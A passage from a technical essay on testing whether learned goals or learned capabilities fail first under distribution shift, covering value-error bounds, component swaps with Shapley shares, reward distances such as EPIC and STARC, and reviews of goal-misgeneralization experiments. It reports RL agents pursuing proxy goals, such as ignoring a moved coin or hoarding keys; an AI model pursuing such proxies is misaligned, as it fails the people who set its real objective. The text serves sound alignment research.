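$$\tilde V(s_0) - V(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left( \Delta R(s_t) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Delta P(s' \mid s_t)\, \tilde V(s') \right)\right],$$

where the average is over the states that the policy visits in the real environment. The value error is thus a discounted sum with two parts per step, the reward error and $\gamma$ times the transition error applied to value. A wrong prediction of the next state counts only as far as the predicted state and the real one differ in value. If the transition module gets the colour of the wall wrong, it adds nothing.

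*Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) derives the transition part differently. Its proof uses one model of the world for the first $j$ steps and the other after that, then adds up the changes from increasing $j$ one step at a time. *MOPO* (2020), a method for learning from recorded data, uses the reverse version, with true values and the states that the policy would visit in the learned model. Both versions are exact, but they can split the same total differently between the modules, so an experimenter should choose one beforehand.

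The eleven-cell corridor illustrates the identity. The agent starts at cell 5 and always walks right, with a discount factor of 0.9. The modules predict a coin at cell 10 and no walls.

- **The coin moves to cell 2.** The transition module is right everywhere. The agent enters cell 10 on its fifth step, where the reward module predicts 1 and the reward is 0. The value error is $0.9^4 \times 1 \approx 0.656$, all of it from the reward module.
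- **A wall appears between cells 7 and 8.** The reward module is right everywhere. From its third step on, the agent pushes against the wall while the transition module keeps predicting cell 8, which is worth 0.90, instead of cell 7, which is worth 0.81. Each push adds a discounted 0.09, and the sum is $0.09 \times (0.9^3 + 0.9^4 + \dots) \approx 0.656$, all of it from the transition module.

One large reward error and an endless series of small transition errors produce the same value error, which a comparison of raw errors would not have shown.

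If the experimenter knows only the largest error that each module can make, the identity gives a bound. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the largest reward error. Let $\varepsilon_P$ be the largest transition error in total variation, which is the amount of probability that the module assigns to the wrong next states. With rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so misplacing $\varepsilon_P$ of the probability changes the expected next value by at most $\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)$. Adding up over all steps gives

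$$\left|\tilde V(s) - V(s)\right| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Researchers call this the simulation lemma. With a discount factor of 0.95, values can reach 20. A reward error of 0.05 can then lower the value by up to 1.0, and a transition error of only 0.01 can lower it by up to 3.8. Some papers measure the transition error as a sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation, so readers comparing two studies should check which measure each uses.

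Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the transition part is too pessimistic. The usual proof lets the module misplace a fresh 0.01 of the probability at every step without end, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. Their own bound takes account of what is left,

$$\left|\tilde V(s) - V(s)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_P)},$$

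and lowers 3.8 to about 3.19. The figure of 1.0 for the reward error stays the same. No better bound is possible, because they also construct a case that reaches it. One state pays 1 point per step for ever, another pays nothing, and the agent stays in the first. The transition module wrongly predicts a 1% chance per step of slipping into the second state and never getting out.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from such bounds that reward errors are not severe compared with transition errors. That would be a bad rule for comparing modules under distribution shift, for three reasons. First, the relative weight of the two errors depends on the task. In the simulation lemma, a unit of transition error counts $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times as much as a unit of reward error, which is 19 times at a discount of 0.95 but 9 times at 0.9. The factor is $H$ in the bound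 that *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives for agents that simulate $H$ steps and then score the outcome once. Second, the simulation lemma assumes the largest error in every state. For the moved coin, where the reward module is off by 1 in two cells, it allows a value error of 10 in a corridor where no return can exceed 1. Third, a module that predicts a single next position and misses by a millimetre already has a total variation error of 1, the maximum, however harmless the miss.

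It's better to measure the two parts of the identity directly. In a simulator, an experimenter can run the policy, record both parts at each step, and estimate $\tilde V$ from rollouts in the learned model. Positive and negative errors can cancel in the sum, so the experimenter should report each part separately.

Even an exact value error only measures how wrong a forecast is, and a wrong forecast doesn't always lead to a worse decision. The agent that missed the moved coin could have earned 0.81 by walking left. The agent behind the wall lost nothing, because no agent could have reached the coin. Lobel and Parr show that an agent which plans perfectly with its modules loses at most twice the largest value error, but the loss can be zero. To find out how much return the agent loses because of a module's errors, the experimenter has to let it plan without them.

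### Swapping in the true functions

A component swap replaces one learned module with the true function and measures the change in return. Two modules give four combinations to run in the test environment, all with the same planner. The returns in this example are invented.

| Transition module | Reward module | Return |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.80 |
| learned | true | 0.60 |
| true | learned | 0.10 |
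| learned | learned | 0.15 |

The agent as trained earns 0.15, so its two modules together cost it 0.65. How much of that is due to each depends on the order in which we introduce them. If the learned transition module comes first, it costs 0.20, because the return falls from 0.80 to 0.60. If it comes second, the return rises from 0.10 to 0.15, so the module brings a gain of 0.05. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, takes the average over all orders:

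$$\phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.80 - 0.60) + (0.10 - 0.15)\right] = 0.075,$$

$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.80 - 0.10) + (0.60 - 0.15)\right] = 0.575.$$

The shares add up to 0.65, and the reward module is responsible for 88% of the loss.

Fixing the transition module alone lowers the return from 0.15 to 0.10, because the robot reaches the wrong desk more reliably and loses the deliveries it used to make by accident. Fixing the reward module alone raises the return to 0.60. An engineer who saw only the shares might expect a perfect transition module to raise the return by about 0.075, so a study should publish all four returns as well as the shares.

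In other systems with several learned parts, improving one part can also make the whole system worse. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes this in a system that writes captions for images. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model can make the models that depend on it worse even after engineers retrain them, for instance when two models' errors used to offset each other. A fall in return after a transition swap therefore does not by itself show that the agent has a wrong goal. The experimenter also has to check that the agent now heads for a specific place.

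The four returns also provide the common scale that the inequality $\delta_A < \delta_C$ lacked. For a shift of size $\delta$, let $C(\delta)$ be the return with only the transitions learned, and $A(\delta)$ the return with only the reward learned, each divided by the return with both true. Here $C = 0.60/0.80 = 0.75$ and $A = 0.10/0.80 = 0.125$. If the threshold is one half, alignment has failed at this size of shift and capability hasn't. Subtracting a random agent's return from all the figures first would be fairer still, because if random behaviour earns 0.10, a useless module would otherwise look partly intact.

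These figures describe the modules only in the test environment, but a module that was already bad in training has not failed to generalize. The experimenter should therefore run the same four combinations in the training environment and compare the results. If the reward module's share of the loss was already 0.50 in training, the shift added only 0.075.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, ran half of such an experiment, though without a distribution shift. Their agents plan from images towards a goal image. They replaced the learned transition module with the real environment and kept the encoder, the search procedure and the measure of distance to the goal, which serves as the reward module here. Success rose from 66.2% to 76.8% when the task was to push a cube. It fell from 87.7% to 85.5% when the task was to walk through a door into another room, but a difference that small could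 easily be due to chance in 600 episodes.

The planner was the main obstacle. In 127 of the 139 failed cube episodes and 86 of the 87 failed room episodes, the search had no successful candidate in either of the two logged rounds of planning. When the researchers gave the same learned transition module a better source of candidate actions, success rose to 94.7% and 99.2%. So a swap can make a poor transition module look harmless because the planner can't use a good one. In the invented example, the planner may be why the return reaches only 0.80 instead of a perfect 1, and a study should report this ceiling. Gao and colleagues did not replace the distance measure with a true one, so we can't compute Shapley shares from their results.

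Keeping the encoder causes another difficulty. The true transition function gives the correct next state, but the learned reward module still receives that state through the encoder. If the encoder fails on unfamiliar images, the swap will make the encoder's errors look like the reward module's. An experimenter can avoid this by training all the modules on the simulator's own state variables, or by treating the encoder as one more module to swap.

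### Adding the value module

With the value module as a third factor, there are eight combinations. Let $v(S)$ be the return when the modules in $S$ are learned and the others are true, with $T$, $R$ and $V$ for transition, reward and value. The value module's share of the loss is

$$\phi_V = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[v(\varnothing) - v(V)\right] + \tfrac{1}{6}\left[v(T) - v(TV)\right] + \tfrac{1}{6}\left[v(R) - v(RV)\right] + \tfrac{1}{3}\left[v(TR) - v(TRV)\right].$$

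Each weight is the fraction of all orders in which the named modules, and no others, come before the value module. The other two shares are calculated the same way. Each additional module doubles the number of runs. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) ran all 16 combinations for language-model agents with four modules, but it replaced a weak model with a stronger one in each module and had no true functions to use.

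A state's value depends on what the agent does next, so the true value function has to be defined relative to a policy. The natural choice is the best policy in the test environment. It is harder to decide whether to retrain the value module after swapping another module. DreamerV3's value module learns only from predicted rewards, as Lee and colleagues point out, so it inherits the reward module's mistakes. In the corridor, an agent with a two-step horizon kept walking away from the moved coin after we corrected its reward module, because the old values still led it towards cell 10. With a frozen value module, swapping in a correct reward module would therefore show no gain, even though the reward module was the source of the error.

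An experimenter should run the swaps both with the value module frozen and with it retrained. Freezing it shows what the agent would do now if someone repaired one part. Retraining it on each combination's rewards and transitions leaves only its own errors. In an actor-critic agent, only the retrained version is informative, because the actor no longer uses the other modules after training.

### Reward errors that change nothing

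Some reward errors have no effect on behaviour. If the parcel robot's reward module predicts 20 points for every delivery instead of 10, its error is large but the robot's plans don't change. A small error can also change behaviour greatly. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that multiplying a reward function by a tiny positive number and by a tiny negative number gives two functions that are almost identical in raw distance but rank all policies in opposite orders.

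A less obvious harmless error is potential-based shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of every transition. A robot with such a reward module might expect points for approaching the addressee's door and an equivalent loss for leaving it. Along a plan of $H$ steps, almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\right] = \gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0).$$

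As $H$ grows, the first term on the right vanishes. The second term is the same for every plan because all plans start in the same state, so shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, however large the single-step errors.

This holds only for an agent that looks ahead indefinitely. A planner like PlaNet's stops after 12 steps, so $\gamma^{12}\Phi(s_{12})$ remains in each plan's score and makes the planner prefer plans that end where $\Phi$ is high. A value module trained on the shaped rewards learns $V - \Phi$, which cancels the leftover term. But if the experimenter then swaps in the true reward and keeps this value module, the score of each plan is off by $-\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$, and the return may fall although neither module was lowering it before the swap. This is another reason to retrain the value module after a swap.

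Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores both kinds of harmless error, called EPIC. It first brings each reward function into a standard form. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for a random action that leads from state $x$ to a random next state, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over random states. The standard form is

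$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m,$$

and the experimenter chooses the distributions from which the random states and actions come. Two functions that differ only by shaping have the same standard form. The distance then depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms, which takes care of rescaling:

$$D(\hat R, R) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho\left(C(\hat R),\, C(R)\right)}{2}}.$$

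It runs from 0 for equivalent reward functions to 1 for opposite ones.

The random draws can pair a state with a next state that no action leads to. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because an impossible transition may become possible when the environment changes. But Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward module was never trained on such transitions and gives inaccurate values for them. EPIC could then report a failure that no robot would run into. Wulfe and colleagues' own distance draws next states from the environment's dynamics, which keeps it closer to transitions that can happen.

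Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances called STARC, which ignores rescaling and shaping and also ignores differences that average out over the possible next states. If a door opens on half of all pushes, for example, STARC treats a reward of 1 for each opening the same as a reward of 0.5 for each push. STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss, so a small distance guarantees that using one reward function in place of the other loses little reward, and a large distance guarantees that some choice of policies would lose a lot. In 49,152 comparisons of reward functions in small random environments, one version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for the distance of Wulfe and colleagues.

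Changing the dynamics can change the STARC distance between two reward functions even when neither function changes. If the door starts to stick and opens on one push in ten, for example, a reward of 0.5 per push is no longer equivalent to a reward of 1 per opening, so the distance grows. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing the distance with the dynamics of the environment in which the agent will be evaluated, which is right for predicting behaviour there. But anyone who then reports that the reward module got worse should add that only the dynamics changed.

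Estimates of these distances can also be far off. In a simulated arm-reaching task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with a shaped copy of itself. They estimated the distance at about 0.90, although the true distance is 0. Their estimate for the function and its negative was about 1.71. They compared four functions with the original, including these two, and the estimates ranked them in the expected order. The estimates can therefore be used to judge which of several reward modules is closest to the truth, but they can't show that a module is exactly right.

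A reward distance also can't be compared directly with a transition error, because the two still have different units. The reward distance is useful for ruling out false alarms before a swap. The experimenter must then be equally lenient with the transition module. Ignoring reward errors that don't affect the plan, while counting every misplaced pixel against the transition module, biases the comparison towards the reverse thesis. The transition part of the value identity is suitably lenient because it counts only mistakes that affect value.

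### Shifts that decide the result in advance

An experimenter can decide the comparison in advance by choosing the shift, because the same robot with the same training can support either thesis. If someone waxes the floor but the addressee stays at the window desk, the transition module makes mistakes and the reward module doesn't, since she is where she was during training. Capability fails first, as the reverse thesis predicts. If the floor stays dry and the addressee moves, the reward module fails and the transition module doesn't, as the thesis predicts.

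Experimenters often use the second kind of shift to study goal misgeneralization, and it suits that purpose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formally define this shift as a rise in the share of situations where pursuing the proxy can reduce the agent's reward. The definition doesn't require any change that would test the agent's beliefs.

Changes in the dynamics can also expose a wrong goal. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent behaves perfectly as long as A is available. If A becomes unreachable, it chooses C, the worst of the three for the user. An observer who classified shifts by what the experimenter changed would call this a shift in dynamics and might blame the transition module. A component swap would correctly show that the fault is in the reward module.

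The best protection is to declare a family of shifts before training. For the parcel robot, the experimenter could list the floor's slipperiness, the stiffness of the doors, the addressee's desk and the colour of her coat, give each a range, and draw test offices at random from those ranges. No list is neutral, and an experimenter who includes ten properties of the floor and one of the addressee has nearly decided the result again. It helps to take the list from records of how offices differ rather than from a search for what breaks the robot.

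*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values to divide a model's drop in accuracy among changes in its surroundings. It gives an example in which two quite different changes cause exactly the same drop. The data alone aren't enough to tell which one occurred, so the list of candidate changes has to come first, as an input to the method. In a simulator, the experimenter can run each change alone and all of them together.

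The shifts should also be matched in strength. Moving a desk three metres and raising slipperiness by 20% have no common unit, but there are two practical substitutes for one.

One measure of a shift's strength is the return that an agent would lose by ignoring the change, as a share of the best return still available. An agent that ignores the moved coin loses all of the available 0.81. The wall in the corridor can't be compared with this shift, because it leaves no return available. If there were a side passage around the wall that added four steps to the route, the best return from cell 5 would be $0.9^8 \approx 0.430$. An agent that ignored the wall would lose all of that, so the two shifts would be equally strong.

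The other substitute is unfamiliarity. Nam and colleagues check each variable of a new task against the training data. All values must lie within the range seen in training, and at least 95% must fall where the training data are not extremely sparse. They then estimate how much of the new task's combined data overlaps with the training data. An experimenter could use this kind of estimate to choose a floor change and a desk change that are about equally unusual. The two substitutes may disagree because a very unusual coat colour can be harmless, so the experimenter should say in advance which one applies.

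Training also has to vary both sides. A robot that has practised on twenty kinds of floor but delivered to only one desk has had no chance to learn that desks differ. A fairer design would train it on five floors and five desks in mixed combinations, and hold out some floors, desks and combinations for the test. A defender of the free-parameter version of the thesis could object that this removes the ambiguity about the goal that real training would contain. Running both designs would address this. If the reward module fails first only when the desk never varied, the cause lies in the training data.

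Finally, results need to be reported separately for each shift, because an average depends on how many shifts of each kind were tested. Suppose the transition module lowers return by 0.40 on each new floor and by nothing with a new desk, and the reward module does the reverse. With one new floor and three new desks, the average loss is 0.10 for the transition module and 0.30 for the reward module. With three floors and one desk, the two averages are reversed. Each shift should also be tested at several strengths, because the thesis is about how far each property extends, and a single strength gives only one point on each curve.

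Unequal supervision and coverage are the main confound in all of these designs, and neither a swap nor a matched shift removes it. A transition module gets a full next state to learn from at every step, while a reward module in a task with rare rewards gets mostly zeros and an occasional 1. The reward module's usual training objective makes this worse, because predicting the 1 a step too late produces two squared errors of 1, whereas predicting 0 throughout produces only one. Lee and colleagues found that DreamerV3's reward module missed most kinds of reward in Crafter, even without a distribution shift. To test whether scarce rewards were to blame, they ensured that at least half of the training sequences on a robot-arm task contained one. The agent improved but still learned more slowly than with smoothed rewards, so scarcity was only part of the cause. A swap on such an agent would assign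 most of the loss to the reward module for reasons unrelated to alignment. A study therefore has to report how many informative examples each module received for each shift, and ideally repeat the comparison with equal numbers.

### A checklist for judging a study

1. **Version and mapping.** Find out which version of the thesis the researchers tested, which module they counted as the goal, and whether they fixed both before the run.
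2. **Units.** Disregard any ranking of modules by raw prediction error, or by percentage increase in it. Look for returns or for contributions to value error.
3. **All combinations.** Look for the return of every combination of true and learned modules, four for two modules and eight for three. If there are only Shapley shares, you can't tell what repairing one module would do.
4. **Ceiling and floor.** Check the return with every module true and the return of random behaviour. If they are close together, the planner or the task hides whatever the modules do.
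5. **Training baseline.** Subtract the losses that the same modules already caused in the training environment.
6. **Value module.** See whether the researchers froze it or retrained it after each swap. In an actor-critic agent, disregard swaps without retraining.
7. **Harmless errors.** Ask whether rescaling or shaping could explain the reward module's errors, and whether the transition module got the same leniency.
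8. **Choice of shift.** For each shift, ask whether you could have named the losing module from the description alone. If so, the result says little about the thesis.
9. **Strength and variety.** Check how the researchers matched the shifts, whether the relevant features of both dynamics and reward varied in training, and whether the conclusion holds shift by shift.
10. **Coverage.** Compare the numbers of informative examples. If the module with fewer of them failed first, the coverage hypothesis explains the result just as well.
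11. **Independent runs.** Count trained agents and environments, not episodes. A thousand episodes with one agent are still a single sample of what training produces.

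## What experiments show about reward, value and policy under shift

The original experiments on goal misgeneralization can't meet most of this checklist because their agents had no reward or transition module to swap. The agents did have a policy network and a value module, which learned different proxies. Later experiments examined which goals agents pursue after many different training histories, and how training can prevent the wrong goals. Only a few studies looked at learned reward modules.

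### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues modified games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. Their agents saw only the screen and learned by PPO, a common actor-critic method. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training but was moved to a random accessible place for the test. The agent still got past the obstacles to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

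The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares helped more. They also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, since such an agent would sometimes run into it by accident. Even the agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than that, so the coin did have some influence on them.

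A maze experiment gave a similar result. During training, the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere in the test, the agent still went to the corner. In a variation, the cheese could be anywhere within a region around the corner during training. Agents trained with larger regions did better in the test, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. These agents saw cheese outside the exact corner in a large share of their levels, whereas the CoinRun agents needed only 2% of levels to have coins that could be anywhere. The games differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the spread of the counterexamples matters as well as their number. A test of the coverage hypothesis would therefore need to count examples of cheese in distant parts of the maze, not just outside the corner.

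In the second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that was placed at random, so it could not rely on location. It then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward was consistent with both goals. The 102 cases are episodes, not separately trained agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later trained many copies on a similar task, and the copies differed in whether they preferred colour or shape.

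In the last game, the agent collects keys and uses them up opening chests, and only the chests give a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. On the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. It sometimes tried to collect the keys shown in the inventory at the top of the screen.

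Langosco and colleagues describe this agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible. But a wrong value estimate could produce the same behaviour without any mistake about the reward. With $k$ keys and $c$ chests, an agent can open at most $\min(k, c)$ chests, so every key is useful in a level with 5 keys and 10 chests, but only five are useful in a level with 10 keys and 5 chests. A value module trained on the first kind of level would correctly assign every key a high value there, but would overrate the surplus keys in the second kind, even if the agent's reward module correctly rewarded only opening chests. A component swap could distinguish these explanations, but these agents have no reward module to swap.

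### An actor and a critic with different proxies

Langosco and colleagues examined the CoinRun agent's critic separately by comparing the values it assigned to 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then changed the end wall so that the agent could run through it. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had learned the same proxy, it would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right, through it.

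The actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "get to the wall", even though the critic was used to train the actor. So no single component held the agent's objective. A planner that used the critic's values would stop at the wall, while the actor from the same training run goes through it, and neither heads for the coin. Correcting the critic therefore might not correct the actor. Langosco and colleagues point out that such differences between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic has learned the true value function.

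"Move right" is also such a simple rule that it may not be a goal in any strong sense. An agent that habitually pressed the right-hand button and reacted well to obstacles would behave the same way.

The main limitation of these tests as evidence for the thesis is that they hardly challenged the agents' capabilities. When the coin moved, jumping, enemies and walls still worked as they had in training. The permeable wall changed the dynamics, but running through it required no new skill. The tests therefore show that a goal can fail while competence survives a shift that barely affects it, but not how far either would extend under shifts that strained both equally. They also don't show whether an agent had a false belief about where the reward was or a goal that didn't involve the coin.

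### Do value estimates generalize worse than policies?

A critic may fail in new levels because it has memorized details of its training levels, which has little to do with goals. Suppose two corridors look almost the same from where the agent stands, but the coin is 4 steps away in one and 9 in the other. The right action is the same in both. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the coin, the values are $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ and $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, so a critic can get both right only by recognizing the individual corridor, perhaps from a stain on the wall. That knowledge is useless in a new corridor. If the actor shares layers with the critic, the actor may also come to depend on the stain.

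Raileanu and Fergus (2021) proposed this explanation in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained six PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 Procgen levels. Agents trained on more levels generalized better but ended training with less accurate value estimates. This fits the explanation, but training on more levels would make values harder to memorize and improve generalization even if neither effect caused the other. They also developed DAAC, a method in which the actor and critic share no parameters.

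In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle and colleagues (2022) measured how independently DAAC and PPO networks learned about different states. In several games, keeping the critic's training signal out of the actor's network made the actor learn about states less independently early in training. DAAC's critic learned about them more independently than the other networks in every game, at least early on. This is better evidence that learning values encourages a network to memorize. But this part of the analysis used training levels, so it doesn't measure how a critic's errors grow under distribution shift.

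Evidence from offline reinforcement learning, where agents learn from a fixed set of recorded experience, suggests the opposite. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that performance often depended less on learning values than on how researchers derived a policy from them and how well that policy generalized at test time. Training the policy further during the test, guided by the value function, improved performance, so the value function must have contained useful information that the policy had not learned. This resembles Millidge's conjecture that a model that judges answers generalizes better than one that produces them.

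Value estimates don't always generalize worse than policies. If a critic fails first, experimenters should check whether it memorized its training levels before treating the failure as evidence of a wrong goal.

### Predicting goals from training histories

The experiments with coins and cheese each tested one proxy chosen in advance. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) instead measured the preferences of 298 agents across many objects. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small random mazes. Most agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. Some training mazes also contained a distractor, an object with no effect on the reward.

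Brown and Young tested the agents on 24 objects, with one colour and two shapes that had never been training goals. They put each agent in mazes with each of the 276 possible pairs of objects and ran 100 episodes per pair. The training reward didn't specify what to do with most of these pairs, so the agents could have chosen erratically.

They mostly didn't. Brown and Young gave each object a score $v$ for each agent, so that the probability of choosing object A over object B is

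$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}.$$

If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can describe its choices. The researchers fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent preferred in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross mainly preferred crosses, though one trained on a red diamond mainly preferred red objects. The first goal also persisted after training on a second, even when the two shared no features. If they did share a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned to value the new feature less than it otherwise would have.

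Brown and Young then tried to predict the preferences from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, represents an agent's goal by ten numbers, $w$. An object with features $\phi$ has the value $\phi \cdot S w$, where the matrix $S$ is the same for all agents and describes how easily the network learns each feature and which features it confuses. Simulated training on an object $g$ raises the value of that object until it reaches a fixed level, and the values of similar objects rise with it. If all values start at zero, another object $x$ ends up with the following share of the training object's value:

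$$\frac{v_x}{v_g} = \frac{\phi_x \cdot S S^{\top} \phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot S S^{\top} \phi_g}.$$

With the matrix Brown and Young fitted, an agent trained on a red cross should value a blue cross about 63% as much as the red cross, and a red diamond about 29% as much. A second stage of training starts from the $w$ the first stage produced, so the early goal still has some influence on what the agent values.

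The method has 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents and predicted the direction of preference correctly in 87.71% of cases. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct in 77.28%. A version that used both stages but not their order reached 87.10%, so the order mattered only a little overall. These figures count correct predictions that an agent would reach neither object. For the choice between the two objects alone, the full method's accuracy was 79.03%.

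The reward left many goals open, as the free-parameter version predicts, and the agents' choices consistently favoured recognizable features. But the training history and the network's biases largely determined which of the open goals an agent acquired. The parameter is therefore much less free given the whole training process than given the reward data alone.

Soares could accept this, because he claims that nothing pulls a system towards the *intended* goal, and a bias towards crosses does not help a designer who wants red things. But a designer who can predict the bias can choose a training history that compensates for it. It is unclear how useful this would be outside mazes, because Brown and Young knew in advance that every goal was a combination of ten colours and shapes, and nobody has such a list for the goals that worry Soares.

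The study also leaves half of the free-parameter prediction untested. It used only one random seed for each training history, so it could not measure how much retrained copies differ, and those differences may account for some of the method's errors. The test mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes, so there was no comparison with errors about dynamics.

### Training on the worst levels

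If an agent learns the wrong goal because counterexamples are rare in training, one remedy is to find them and train on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied when this works, using a true goal, a proxy goal and a set of levels. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, and $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best return for the true goal. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, the share of $C$-distinguishing levels rises from $\alpha$ in training to $\beta$ in deployment, and the remaining levels are all non-distinguishing. The risk is greatest when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

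Ordinary training maximizes the average return, so if the cheese is moved away from the corner in one level out of a hundred, a mouse that still heads for the corner and loses 0.8 of the return in that level has an average loss of only 0.008. The alternative is to minimize the largest expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible return. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, so this mouse would face only levels where the cheese has been moved, and its average loss would be 0.8.

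The guarantee takes a few steps. Assume that the agent can see which level it is in. Some policy is then best in every level at once, and its largest regret is 0. Any policy $\pi$ within $\varepsilon$ of this optimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture of levels $\Lambda$, including the one it meets in deployment:

$$\max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \Lambda) - V(\pi; \Lambda) \le \varepsilon.$$

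The guarantee holds for any proxy, so nobody has to identify the proxy. But it covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and it assumes that training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical approximations. One, a version of prioritized level replay, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, about a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. When ACCEL was given the exact best return for each level, it remained robust in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 was a distinguishing level, the smallest share tested.

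Without such access, the methods have to estimate the best return, for instance from the highest return achieved so far. This estimate caused the clearest failure, in a game with keys and chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels had only three chests, so agents rarely achieved a high return in them by chance. The estimated regret was therefore too low, and the adversary neglected these levels. The less advanced methods also failed in other environments when distinguishing levels were very rare. If training contained none, ACCEL could prevent the failure only if its random changes could create some, for example by moving the cheese.

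These results favour the coverage hypothesis, since training more often on informative levels was usually enough to correct the goal. A defender of the thesis can reply that the researchers assumed a correct reward in those levels, and that getting one is the hard part.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also suggest that more capable AI systems should be better adversaries, and so better at finding the levels that expose a wrong goal. Capability would then help alignment generalize, contrary to what Soares expects. This seems plausible where a simulator can produce the dangerous situations and someone can score them correctly. Otherwise, a better adversary would only find more levels where the reward is unreliable.

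### Reward modules in model-based agents

Direct measurements of learned reward modules under distribution shift are scarce. Lee and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers had "largely overlooked" accurate reward models compared with world models, and more recent work often leaves reward models out. *RENEW* (2026), which uses preferences to repair world models, notes that such models may also predict rewards but deals only with dynamics. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) tested model-based agents on new Procgen levels. Also training the model to predict its observations helped a lot when agents trained on at least 100 levels, but barely at all when they trained on 10. These results measure the returns of whole agents, so they don't separate errors about reward from errors about dynamics.

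The closest study, *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2024), compares reward and dynamics errors in the same agents. The researchers gave two model-based agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, a variety of image encoders, some trained beforehand on large image collections and others learned from scratch with the agent. They tested the agents with colours, sizes, objects and positions held out from training. They also used 200 recorded trajectories to measure the prediction errors of agents trained on a different, pendulum swing-up task. Encoders that produced smaller reward errors tended to produce better performance (a correlation of −0.66), while the correlation for dynamics errors was only −0.22.

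This doesn't support the conclusion that the reward module is the weak point under shift. The errors came from a single task, and the recorded trajectories were not a separate test of new conditions. The reported significance levels imply about 17 data points. With that many, the 95% intervals for reward (−0.87 to −0.26) and dynamics (−0.63 to 0.29) overlap considerably.

The dynamics errors are also hard to compare because each encoder produces its own latent states and the two agents' errors were in different units. These differences alone could weaken the correlation between dynamics errors and performance. Reward errors don't have this problem. Schneider and colleagues suspect that the pre-trained encoders left out information that the reward module needed. If so, the module's errors came from missing information rather than a wrong goal.

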